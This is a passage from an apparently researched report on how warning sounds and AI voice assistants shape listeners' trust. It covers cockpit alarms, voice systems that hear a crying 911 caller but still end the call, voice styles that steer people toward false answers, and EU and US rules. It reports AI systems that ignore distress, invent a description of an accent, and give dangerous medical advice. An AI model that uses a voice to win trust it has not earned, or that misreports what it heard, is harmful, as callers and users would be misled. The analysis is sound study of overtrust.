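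The voice rated most urgent on average imitated a man shouting from a distance. It scored 3.34 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the same speaker's ordinary voice, even though its recordings were much quieter. A voice can therefore suggest urgency through the effort of shouting without being loud. But listeners found this voice the least pleasant and the hardest to understand, possibly because it was so quiet. More urgent phrases also tended to be less pleasant (a correlation of −0.72), and drivers who dislike a warning may ignore it or switch it off.

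Loudness involves a similar trade-off. In laboratory tests by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, louder warnings seemed more noticeable and urgent, but also more annoying. In its road tests, signals at 65 decibels typically lost much of their urgency in noisier conditions, such as with the windows open. In *Changes in Psychoacoustic Recognition and Brain Activity by Types of Fire Alarm*, older adults heard less urgency than young adults in every alarm tested. A designer who sets a warning's urgency in a quiet office with young colleagues may misjudge how it will sound to an older driver on a motorway.

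### Do urgent warnings work better?

People can rate a warning as urgent without responding to it any better. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite an experiment in which drivers reacted 1.3 seconds faster to a warning of an imminent collision than to one about a weak GPS signal. That difference could matter a great deal, because in another experiment they cite, half the drivers veered off the road when given only two seconds' notice of a closed lane. But the two warnings described different situations, so drivers had good reason to react faster to the collision warning whatever the voice sounded like.

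Carryl Baldwin's experiments test safety more directly. Drivers in a simulator heard a spoken warning just before situations with a high risk of a crash. *Verbal Collision Avoidance Messages of Varying Perceived Urgency Reduce Crashes* (Baldwin and May, 2005) varied both the warning word and its volume.

| Word | Played quietly | Played loudly |
|---|---|---|
| "Notice" | Low urgency, less effective | Moderate urgency, most effective |
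| "Danger" | Moderate urgency, most effective | High urgency, less effective |

Baldwin (2007) reports in *Acoustic and Semantic Warning Parameters Impact Vehicle Crash Rates* that warnings of intermediate urgency reduced crashes significantly more than those of low or high urgency, and worked particularly well for drivers over 65. She describes loudness levels of 70 and 85 decibels, and most people would hear the second as nearly three times as loud as the first. The two papers may describe some of the same drivers, so we shouldn't count them as independent results.

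The crash rates show that the most urgent-sounding warning isn't necessarily the safest. Drivers may miss a mild warning, while a loud "danger" may startle them just as they need to steer, but the crash rates don't establish whether this is the reason.

An urgent tone didn't help people identify warnings faster either. Defence Research and Development Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016) describes two experiments by Robert Arrabito, in which people had to identify spoken cockpit warnings while doing a visual task. A man and a woman had recorded each warning in a monotone, an urgent voice and a whisper. In quiet conditions, people identified the monotone and urgent warnings fastest. Against a background of chatter, they did best with the man's voice in either of those two styles. (Bazilinskyy and de Winter found the opposite for car noise, in which a woman's voice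 was easier to understand. Both studies used few voices, so neither is a good guide to men's and women's voices in general.)

*The impact of spoken action words on performance* suggests that a word's meaning may matter more than how urgently someone says it, at least when the word relates to the task. Hearing "stop" slowed people's responses in a visual task, while hearing "press" did not. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* reports that NHTSA's guidelines recommend limiting a spoken warning to a single word or a short phrase with as few syllables as possible. An assistant that explains itself in full sentences would not follow this recommendation, even if it sounded urgent.

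### The evidence for an "urgent voice"

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues advise designers of emergency systems to use a higher pitch and faster speech for immediate hazards. They base this advice on three studies of safety, which they describe as consistent.

| Setting | Participants | Whose voice the researchers analysed | Quality score out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-warden simulation | 30 | The machine's | 8 |
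| Driving simulation | 75 | The participants' | 13 |
| Security screening | 88 | The participants' | 15 |

In the driving and security studies, researchers looked for signs of trust in how participants spoke to the machine. If people who trust a machine answer it in a higher-pitched voice, pitch may help researchers measure trust, but that doesn't mean the machine should speak at a higher pitch. The reviewers acknowledge in their summary table that the machine's acoustic features were "not examined", although the fire study did examine them. They also contradict themselves about the driving study, linking greater trust to higher-pitched replies in their discussion but to lower pitch in their table of results.

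So only the fire study tests the advice. Participants played an online game in which a voice guided them out of a burning building. Some heard a calm voice, slow and even, while others heard an urgent one that was faster and higher, with more varied intonation. The researchers used recordings of human voices and changed all three features together, so we can't tell which mattered. People rated the urgent voice as more trustworthy and better suited to the emergency. The researchers also timed the evacuations, but they report advantages only in the ratings.

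With 30 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, about one standard deviation if half of them heard each voice. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate its size. The experiment's quality score was the joint lowest in the review, though the reviewers note that their scores reflect what a paper reports, not necessarily how good its evidence is. The experiment also compared two voices, not right and wrong directions. If an urgent voice makes people trust any direction more, it would help when the exit is clear but hurt when the route leads into the fire.

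The reviewers suggest making the first alert highly urgent and later ones calmer, so that people don't tire of the alarm. This is sensible, but their evidence that urgency wears off comes from the security study, which found that the link between participants' own voices and their trust weakened over time. That study didn't test how people respond to prolonged listening to an urgent machine voice.

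Emergency dispatchers learn to do almost the opposite of what the review advises. US training standards call for a "calm and controlled tone of voice", according to *Found in Translation*, an article on how dispatchers speak to police officers. Ford's (2025) thesis of the same title found that a dispatcher who sounds agitated can increase officers' stress, while a monotone may lead them to underestimate a threat. The advice may conflict less than it seems to, because a fire alarm has to get people moving within a second or two, whereas a dispatcher may have to keep someone thinking clearly for ten minutes. An AI system that both raises the alarm and talks people through what to do would need to change its voice between the two.

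### Warnings that pilots ignore

Too little compliance can also kill people. When an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, a voice in the cockpit calls out "terrain" or "pull up". Over two decades, these systems have cut by 98% the number of accidents in which airline crews fly a working aircraft into the ground, according to NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association. NBAA also cites 38 jets and turboprops in accidents between 2017 and 2025, with 114 deaths, though these figures don't show how many of the crews had ignored a warning. It is asking pilots why they don't respond to warnings in time. Richard Meikle, who leads this work, describes response rates as "generally quite poor" regardless of time of day or visibility. He thinks some crews believe they have more time than they do, or doubt that the warning is real.

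A more forceful command doesn't seem to make pilots respond much more often or sooner. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports an analysis of more than 18 million flights by Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell, which makes one of these warning systems. Pilots responded at similar rates to "terrain, terrain" and "terrain, pull up", and most often within two seconds whatever the alert. Ishihara had expected "pull up" to get more and faster responses than milder alerts. The low response to some alerts may have been reasonable, because pilots flying in clear daylight often didn't have to respond, and the data don't include the weather or the time of day.

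Pilots also had reason to doubt the warnings. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that, in British data from 2005 and 2006, terrain systems produced seven times as many false and nuisance warnings as genuine ones. Honeywell's data show some of the causes, none of which a more urgent voice would have fixed. Of the warnings about flying too low for that stage of a flight, 57% were false, mainly because of faulty height readings or switches. Almost half of another group of terrain warnings occurred because the system's database didn't include the runway where the aircraft was about to land.

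When there are seven false warnings for every genuine one, a pilot who believes that any given warning is probably false has calibrated trust in the system. But that pilot should still pull up, because ignoring the warning carries a one-in-eight chance of a crash. Obeying is better as long as a crash is more than eight times as bad as a needless climb, and it is far worse than that. The exception is a pilot who can see that the ground is nowhere near.

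People can therefore judge a warning's accuracy correctly and still trust it too little to act on it. They can also rely too much on some spoken advice, even when they know how accurate it is. For example, an assistant that is right 95% of the time about drug combinations deserves considerable trust, but someone should still check its answer with a pharmacist if a mistake could be fatal and checking takes five minutes.

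Meikle describes a training exercise in which the crew receives the wrong altimeter setting, so the flight instruments show the aircraft on the correct path while it descends towards the ground. A terrain warning then contradicts the instruments that pilots normally trust most. They may well dismiss the warning for that reason, although the disagreement should worry them.

Sounding urgent all the time would make the problem worse. Pilots of the Canadian Griffon helicopter told Arrabito's team that the warning sounds that seemed most urgent were the least important. Defence Research and Development Canada explains that designers had developed each sound separately, and that anaesthetists face the same confusion in operating theatres. People at home could also become confused about which alerts matter most if every voice assistant company adopts an urgent voice for its own alerts.

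### What older assistants got wrong

An assistant's spoken advice can be wrong in many more ways than an alarm can. Past failures include the dangerous medical answers in Bickmore and colleagues' 2018 study and Alexa's 2021 suggestion to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug.

Murk and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, found that assistants could also fail by giving no useful answer. They asked each of four assistants eight spoken questions about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Of the 32 replies, nine suggested calling the emergency services and 11 gave CPR instructions, but only four gave them aloud, which matters because someone doing chest compressions can't stop to read a screen.

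Those assistants often matched a question to a passage from a website and read it out, without asking anything about the situation. Current voice systems can hold a conversation, ask follow-up questions and remember the answers. Many also process the sound of the caller's voice directly. These improvements remove the main cause of the garbled Xanax answer, but a system can now make mistakes about the caller as well as about medicine.

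*Can Voices Predict Emergency Severity?*, an exploratory study of ambulance calls, found that callers more often spoke at a higher pitch, faster and with more variation in loudness when the patient was in a critical condition. These features also make a warning sound urgent, but here they come from a person reacting to something. The researchers suggest that software could use them to help dispatchers judge how serious a call is. Tone can only supplement the words, though, because a calm caller may still be describing a heart attack.

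### The crying caller

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested whether current systems act on what they hear. They used OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played a 911 dispatcher calling back after a call had just dropped. A caller with a synthetic voice, either calm or crying, said that the call was an accident and everything was fine. Guidance for US dispatchers implies that they should send someone to check that the crying caller is safe.

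All four systems ended the call with the crying caller in all five attempts, as they did with the calm caller. In a second test, the systems played a bank's fraud officer checking a transfer of $8,400. They approved it in 19 of 20 attempts when the customer sounded frightened, and in all 20 when the customer sounded calm.

This wasn't usually because the systems couldn't hear the emotion. The researchers played the opening of each call on its own and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini and the larger Qwen model reliably detected the emotion, and the larger Qwen model made no mistakes on the emotional or neutral recordings. A text model given only the words of the same openings never said that the speaker was distressed or frightened, so the other systems must have picked up the emotion from the voice. The smaller Qwen model called the crying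 caller distressed every time, but it also called the calm caller distressed in 15 of 20 attempts.

Bartelds and colleagues then instructed the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. In a stronger version of the instruction, they also told it not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested distress or pressure. The table combines results from the four systems, with 20 attempts in each cell.

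| Cautious response | No extra instruction | Told to attend to the voice | Also told not to act on words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the crying caller on the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Held up the frightened customer's transfer | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Held up the calm customer's transfer | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Instructing the systems to pay attention to the voice made them slightly more cautious with the bank's customers, but hardly better at distinguishing frightened customers from calm ones. The stronger instruction made a real difference at the bank but almost none on the emergency call.

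The wording of the tasks may explain part of this. The dispatcher's instructions described "a short, routine callback", which could have encouraged the systems to finish quickly, and didn't mention sending the police. But a fraud officer with doubts has an obvious alternative to approving a transfer. A fairer test of the emergency call would tell the system what it could do instead of hanging up.

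The small number of attempts also limits what the experiment shows. If each attempt is independent, a system that fails five out of five could still respond correctly up to 45% of the time. The 20 failures together rule out an average success rate above about 14%, but only for one caller with one script. Five people listened to the recordings and all heard the crying, but the researchers didn't ask them or any trained dispatchers whether to end the call. So the experiment shows that the systems ignored an obvious sign of distress, but not how much worse they are at this job than people.

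With the stronger instruction, the systems more often remarked on the caller's distress before ending the call anyway. This could be worse than not mentioning it. A caller who hears a sympathetic voice say that they sound upset will probably assume that the system has taken this into account and may accept its judgement that no one needs to come. The small sounds of attention in ChatGPT's voice could have the same effect, because they encourage people to trust how well the system listens, which is separate from trusting its facts.

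A system's report of how a speaker sounds isn't reliable either. When Bartelds and colleagues played GPT Realtime 2 an Australian voice reading a passage about Italy, the model identified an Italian accent and described features of the sound that weren't there. A system could likewise tell a supervisor that a caller sounded calm just because the caller had said everything was fine.

Bartelds and colleagues cite two explanations from other researchers for why models favour words. Many of these systems began as text models and may have kept favouring words after developers added speech. The part of the system that processes sound may also lose vocal detail before its output reaches the language model, which may ignore some of what remains. Lost detail can't be the main problem for the crying caller, since three of the systems could detect the crying but didn't use that information.

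The study came out a month before GPT-Live, so its results don't apply directly to ChatGPT's current voice.

A system that reacted to every sign of distress would also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who say they dialled by accident are in danger, and all 10 sound distressed. If the system also detects distress in 10% of the other 990, it will send help to 109 people, of whom only 10 need it. About one alarm in 11 would be genuine, a slightly worse ratio than British pilots faced. Police officers who kept arriving at safe homes might start to take these calls less seriously.

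### The hesitant "okay"

Doubt can be easy to miss in speech, since it may show only as a slight pause before "okay". *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice doubt and act on it. In each of its 480 scenarios, a simulated user asks for something such as a cheap flight but doesn't at first mention three other needs. The assistant can ask questions or recommend one of 11 options, and it succeeds if it ends up recommending the best one.

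The researchers wrote two versions of the user's replies. If the assistant suggests a night flight, the user in one version might say, "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other version, the user says only "That could work" in a hesitant voice. An assistant that notices the hesitation should ask another question instead of booking the flight.

The table gives the average success rates of two models that can process sound, when the user showed doubt only by tone.

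| Information the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Words only | 14.3% |
| Words and sound | 15.1% |
| Words and the model's own written judgement of whether the user was satisfied | 39.6% |
| Words and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

Hearing the voice made almost no difference. But when the researchers had the model write down whether the user seemed satisfied before deciding what to do, its success rate more than doubled. In a separate test, the better of the two models judged the user's satisfaction correctly 85% of the time, compared with 92% for human listeners. As in the emergency call, the models could detect something that they didn't act on. Writing the judgment down may help because these models are much better at using words, and designers could build this step into a voice system.

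Liu and colleagues also gave five text models the correct judgement about the user's doubt. The models settled on a worse option too early in 69.7% of conversations without this information and in 26.7% with it. So this small piece of information helped mostly by keeping the conversation going.

These results still seem relevant to current systems, even though the two models that could process sound were small and already old by mid-2026. Much stronger systems had the same difficulty with the crying caller. Writing down a judgement may not help those systems as much, however, and it may not work in an emergency. Even with perfect information about the user's satisfaction, the models in *Hear2Act* chose the best option only about 40% of the time.

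### One emergency call

Suppose a man collapses at home and his wife asks a voice system for help. It asks whether he is breathing. He is gasping every few seconds, which often happens when the heart has stopped. Gasping like this isn't normal breathing, and he needs chest compressions immediately. His wife hesitates and says, "Yes, I think so." The system tells her to roll him onto his side and watch him until the ambulance arrives.

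Her answer offers the best chance to avoid the mistake. In writing it looks like a yes, but her voice suggests that she isn't sure. A system that acted on her doubt would ask what the breathing sounds like or how often he takes a breath. The microphone might also pick up the gasps, which a transcript would probably leave out. If the system receives all of this audio but relies only on the words, it will give the wrong instruction.

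A bystander giving first aid might catch the system's error if the system states its reason. If it says, "Because he's breathing normally, roll him onto his side," she can reply that his breathing isn't normal. If it says only "Roll him onto his side now," she doesn't hear the assumption she could have corrected. An urgent voice could make this worse by getting her to act before she has thought about it. She also can't see whether the advice is working until it is too late.

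A human dispatcher listening to the call could recognise the gasping and interrupt. A dispatcher supervising several calls through transcripts would see "Yes, I think so" followed by advice that suits a breathing patient, and would have no reason to step in. Anyone reviewing the transcript the next day would miss the mistake for the same reason. Bartelds and colleagues make this point about the crying caller, whose transcript looks like a perfectly good conversation.

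This is why adding more checks may not make the call much safer. Suppose the system's check of its own work, a supervising dispatcher and an automatic monitor would each miss half of all dangerous mistakes. If their misses are independent, about 12 or 13 of every 100 such mistakes will get past all three. If all three rely on the same transcript and miss the same mistakes, 50 will get through. Giving one of them the call audio could help more than adding a fourth check that reads the transcript.

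Every extra question also delays compressions for patients whose relatives answered clearly and correctly at the start. The system should therefore ask more questions when the caller sounds unsure and otherwise move on to the instructions. To do this, it must take the caller's tone into account in its decisions.

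## Can a voice be designed to win undeserved trust, and what do the rules say?

In one small experiment, a synthetic voice that sounded authoritative made people far more likely to choose a false answer. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, but the ban would probably apply only to a company that deliberately exploited a voice in this way and caused serious harm. Neither the Act nor the main US rules on AI voices require a machine to sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

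### Five voices and a false answer

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a voice can work as a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices that benefit a company rather than themselves. They used a commercial speech engine to make female Mandarin voices in five styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each style had a normal and an exaggerated version. They compared these voices with a neutral one similar to an ordinary assistant's.

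The main study had 36 participants, with an average age of 22.6. They listened to recordings on a website for two kinds of task, shopping and question answering. Sometimes they chose between options, one of which the researchers wanted them to pick. In question answering, that option was false. At other times they used a seven-point scale to rate a claim or their willingness to buy something.

The table shows how often people chose the target.

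| Task and voice | Neutral voice | Styled voice | Difference in percentage points | Increase as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, authoritative | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 240.5% |
| Questions, emotional | 27.2% | 81.8% | 54.6 | 200.7% |
| Questions, friendly | 34.8% | 55.9% | 21.1 | 60.8% |
| Shopping, authoritative | 2.9% | 35.3% | 32.4 | 1,117.2% |
| Shopping, exaggerated authoritative | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2,027.6% |

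The last figure is the abstract's headline result. It is the difference, 58.8 points, divided by the starting share, 2.9%. In question answering, the authoritative voice moved almost as many choices (54.6 points), but the percentage increase is about one-eighth as large because more people chose the target to begin with.

The headline increase of about 2,000% is also very unstable because the starting share was tiny. The shopping percentages match a rise from 1 choice out of 34 to 21 out of 34. If one more person had picked the target with the neutral voice, the increase would have been 950%, while the difference in percentage points would have fallen only from 59 to 56.

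The question-answering result also seems to come from a small number of choices, since its percentages match a rise from 5 to 17 out of 22. But if those choices were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 experiments. Something about the authoritative version changed what people chose.

### Was it the voice?

The wording may have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the text to suit each voice and avoid a mismatch that might have sounded strange. They describe these changes as minimal, but even a short phrase such as "experts agree" could make a false answer more convincing. The target may also have stood out because it sounded different from the other options.

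We also can't attribute the effect to the low pitch and slow pace that the researchers associate with authority. The normal authoritative voice was only about 10 hertz lower than the neutral one and 13% slower. The normal friendly voice was lower still, although it was meant to be higher. Both urgent voices were meant to be fast but were slower than the neutral voice by the researchers' own measure. Listeners may have responded to other qualities, such as the rougher sound of the authoritative voice.

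The voices affected people's ratings differently from their choices. In question answering, the urgent voice lowered trust in false claims from 4.78 to 3.85 out of 7, and the friendly voice lowered it from 4.91 to 4.42. The emotional voice raised trust slightly, from 4.97 to 5.20, but lowered it from 4.41 to 3.47 when people judged the credibility of reviews. One participant felt that the friendly voice didn't sound serious about the subject. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that urgent tones boost compliance in question answering.

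A pleasant voice can evidently make people more sceptical. Similarly, in a trivia experiment from the Georgia Tech research, the more humanlike people thought an AI was, the less often they changed their answers after seeing the AI's answers.

Zhang and colleagues used the authoritative voice only in the tasks where people made choices, so we don't know whether it also raised trust ratings. They also didn't test whether it would make people more likely to choose true answers. If it worked equally well for those, a company with an accurate assistant might have a good reason to use it. Still, few voice experiments record whether people choose false information, and the effect in this one was much larger than the effects of pitch and speed in the investment games.

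### A better voice for the same dinner

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) tested a less obvious form of influence in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*. They asked 101 people which meal sounded more appealing in each of four pairs. For 73 of them, an older synthetic voice described one meal in each pair and a more natural neural voice described the other. The other 28 heard the older voice describe both. The researchers matched the meals for features such as whether they were vegetarian, and varied which voice described which meal.

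People tended to prefer the meals the neural voice described, a small-to-medium effect (p = 0.033). The statistics suggest that the test counted each person twice, once for the meals they chose and once for those they rejected. If so, counting each person once would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is weaker evidence.

The neural voices were also faster, at 150 and 180 words a minute compared with 100 for the older voice, and higher and more varied in pitch. A separate group of 50 listeners found them easier to understand and more enjoyable. Any of these differences could have made a meal sound better. Dubiel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which people found a standard synthetic voice more trustworthy than a neural one, so a more natural voice isn't always trusted more.

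Afterwards, people rated seven possible influences on their choices, such as ingredients and health. They rated the way the voice presented the meals lowest, though significantly lower than only three of the others. So people may not realise that a voice has influenced them. But preferring one dinner to another isn't a mistake, so the experiment shows a way to steer people, not evidence of overtrust.

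### Enjoying an assistant and recognising a machine

People who enjoy talking to an assistant may worry less about its risks. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities did not seem to reduce perceived risk directly.

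The survey measured opinions about security, not whether an assistant's answers are correct. The researchers also didn't assign people to assistants with different voices and compare the results. Someone who isn't worried about privacy may simply find it easier to enjoy an Alexa, in which case the enjoyment wouldn't be the cause of their lack of worry.

Some people don't know they are listening to a machine. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the openings of 16 scam calls. Human speakers recorded half of them, and a commercial speech engine produced the rest from the same scripts. The scripts included fillers such as "um", and each human or synthetic voice delivered them both calmly and urgently.

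Listeners identified the source correctly 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which was counted as wrong. If a quarter of the answers were "unsure" and the rest were random guesses between the two kinds of voice, the expected score would be 37.5%. A separate measure of how well listeners could tell the voices apart was close to zero, which fits guessing better than consistently mistaking one kind for the other.

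Many listeners took pauses and fillers as signs of a real person. A scammer could therefore use a machine voice that says "um" to pass as human, even if the "um" makes a particular claim sound less certain.

Bhatti and colleagues did not ask whether listeners believed the callers or would have followed their instructions. Recognising a machine might not protect people much. Bhatti and colleagues cite work by Tu and colleagues in which people often complied with scam calls despite expressing suspicion.

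### What the EU bans

The AI Act came into force in 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026, postponed some of them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The dates that matter most for voices are now as follows.

| Requirement | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation or deception | February 2025 |
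| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |

The first date comes from the European Commission's *AI Act* page. PYMNTS's *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Put Financial Institutions on Compliance Front Line* (2026) reports the August start of the transparency rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the later date for marking audio from older systems. The law firms White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, give the new dates for high-risk systems.

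The ban on manipulation in Article 5 comes closest to covering a persuasive voice. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if several conditions all hold. The AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

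According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when a company does not intend to manipulate. However, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* reports that the Commission's guidelines may exempt incidental manipulation. The guidelines' example of a purposefully manipulative technique is background audio or images that make users anxious and so change their behaviour. An anxious voice could have the same effect.

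### Would a confident voice break the law?

The answer probably depends on how the company chose the voice and what people lost by following it. Here are three invented cases.

| What the company does | Purposeful technique? | Significant harm? | Probably banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a health assistant a confident voice because users like it, and more people follow its wrong answers | No | Yes | No |
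| Tests voices to sell more expensive takeaway meals | Yes | No | No |
| Tests voices and keeps the one that sells the most of a ruinous investment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first case matters most for overtrust. In it, the company doesn't want to mislead anyone, and the voice may help when the assistant is right. A regulator could argue that the company knew about the effect and kept the voice anyway, which would make the manipulation look less incidental. Even then, the ban doesn't set a minimum accuracy for assistants that sound confident.

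Calling the voice subliminal would avoid the question of purpose, but a voice that people can hear may not qualify. Freshfields describes subliminal techniques as ones that influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Zhang's participants identified the voice styles correctly 76% of the time, and many said that the voice affected their decisions. Dubiel's participants heard the voices just as clearly but didn't think they mattered much. Whether a voice counts as subliminal may therefore depend on whether awareness means noticing the sound or understanding its effect.

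It would also be difficult to prove that the voice caused a particular decision. In the earlier invented example, listeners followed 40% of wrong answers from a plain voice and 70% from a confident one. Assuming the confident voice put nobody off, about 40 of every 70 people who followed a wrong answer from it would have followed the plain voice too, so any one of them would more likely than not have made the same mistake anyway. But a regulator comparing the two groups could show that the confident voice misled 30 more people in every 100, and the best evidence for this might be the company's own tests of its voices.

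Dubiel and colleagues warned in 2024 of a regulatory gap around voice agents, noting that guidance on dark patterns mostly concerns what people see on screens. The AI Act has since narrowed that gap because its ban covers sound as well as images, but it does not specify how much influence from a voice is too much.

### Telling people, and watching the machine

The AI Act requires companies to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This addresses the confusion that Bhatti and colleagues found, at least for companies that obey the law, but scammers will ignore it. Hidden marks in synthetic audio could help software detect scammers' calls, but only if the speech engine adds the marks and they are still detectable over the phone.

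Disclosure does less to protect listeners from wrong answers, because someone who knows that a voice is artificial still doesn't know whether to believe it. In LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI?*, researcher Dr Schmitt worries that a very human-sounding voice could encourage too much trust in settings such as surgery and financial advice, even among people who know it is a machine. In the Bayreuth investment experiment, disclosing a bank's interest in the advice didn't reduce its chatbot's influence.

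The rules on human oversight deal with overreliance more directly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. From December 2027, this requirement should apply to systems that assess emergency calls, which the Act classes as high-risk. But it protects against misplaced trust by the supervisor, and the caller may never speak to a supervisor. A general voice assistant that answers a question about Xanax probably isn't a high-risk system.

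The Act could also complicate one possible improvement, which is to have systems listen for distress in a caller's voice, as the simulated emergency dispatchers should have done. The European Commission lists emotion recognition among high-risk uses, and the Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons. A system that listened for distress might therefore have more rules to follow than one that ignored it.

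### US rules on AI voices

US law mostly concerns unwanted calls and deception about who or what is speaking. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one. The rule doesn't cover how confident the voice sounds, or assistants that people choose to consult.

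Since 2019, California has banned companies from using an online bot to mislead people about whether it is human in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. A bot that is disclosed as a machine can still sound far more confident than is justified.

The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. It could argue that an authoritative voice is deceptive because it implies expertise the system lacks. It could also call the voice unfair if it caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. The last condition could protect a confident voice on an accurate system, because that voice may lead to more correct decisions overall, as in the invented example.

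### What developers say

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model behind an earlier ChatGPT voice, OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice could worsen the misplaced trust that false answers already cause. It also reported that some early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model.

The same document described a test of political persuasion with more than 3,800 people. Recordings of the AI voice shifted opinions 78% as much as recordings of humans did, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as those with humans. OpenAI concluded that the voice model was no more persuasive than a person. This is reassuring about political persuasion, but people can still overtrust a less persuasive adviser if its answers are also less accurate. The AI and the humans also differed in what they said, so the test did not isolate the effect of voice.

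In its text-to-speech guide, OpenAI has told developers to make clear to listeners that the voice is AI-generated. As with the EU's disclosure rule, listeners learn what they are hearing but not how far to believe it. The emotional reliance tests in the company's GPT-Live system card concern people becoming too attached to the assistant, but someone with no attachment to it could still take the wrong dose of a medicine because it sounded certain.

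## What brings a listener's trust closer to the system's accuracy?

Giving people evidence they can check, and getting them to check it, is the best-supported remedy, though nearly all the support comes from experiments with text. Hesitant voices and cautious wording have mostly either made no difference or made people doubt right and wrong answers alike. Few remedies work in an emergency, when nobody has time to check the advice, so developers have to establish beforehand that it is good.

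### How to tell whether a remedy works

A remedy for overtrust should reduce how often people follow wrong advice more than it reduces how often they follow right advice. A voice that merely sounds less trustworthy does not do this, because it makes people less likely to follow any advice, right or wrong.

Showing people more about how a system reached its advice doesn't always bring their trust closer to its accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined a car's photos with its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice. Others also saw what the system concluded from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, which might have helped them spot its mistakes. The people who saw these separate conclusions followed correct advice more often (77.4% instead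 of 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). The system was right three times out of four, so the extra agreement probably did more good than harm, but people were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

The advice was more persuasive when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged for the system to be right 75% of the time in either case. Showing people that the assessments disagreed didn't change their decisions.

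### An unsure tone that means something

Listeners already take hesitation as a sign of doubt, so one remedy is to make a voice hesitate when its answer is likely to be wrong. The two invented assistants from earlier each get 80 answers in 100 right and hesitate over 30. One hesitates at random, while only 18 of the other's 30 hesitant answers are right.

Suppose listeners follow 90% of fluent answers and 60% of hesitant ones. When they don't follow an answer, they either guess and are right half the time, or check elsewhere and are right 90% of the time.

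| Voice | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions out of 100 if doubters guess | Correct decisions out of 100 if doubters check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hesitates | 90% | 90% | 77 | 81 |
| Hesitates at random | 81% | 81% | 74 | 82 |
| Hesitates when likely to be wrong | 83% | 72% | 76 | 84 |

Hesitating over doubtful answers brings listeners' trust closer to the system's accuracy, but hesitating at random does not. If listeners' only alternative is to guess, though, they make slightly fewer correct decisions when the system hesitates over doubtful answers than when it never hesitates, because those answers are still right 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. An unsure tone therefore helps only when listeners have a more reliable option than following the advice.

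The closest experiments are in two 2024 papers on uncertain weather forecasts. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues gave people a fictional budget of $12,000 to keep a town's roads free of ice for 12 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $3,000 if they froze. It was best to salt when the chance of freezing was at least one in three. People received the forecasts as speech, text or a chart.

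In the first experiment, with 109 people, listeners trusted the forecasts most, with ratings 9–17% higher than for text and 6–14% higher than for charts. They also made risky decisions more often than people who saw charts, leaving the roads unsalted when they should have salted them. In the second experiment, with 396 people, listeners again trusted the forecasts more than people who saw charts did, but they didn't make riskier decisions.

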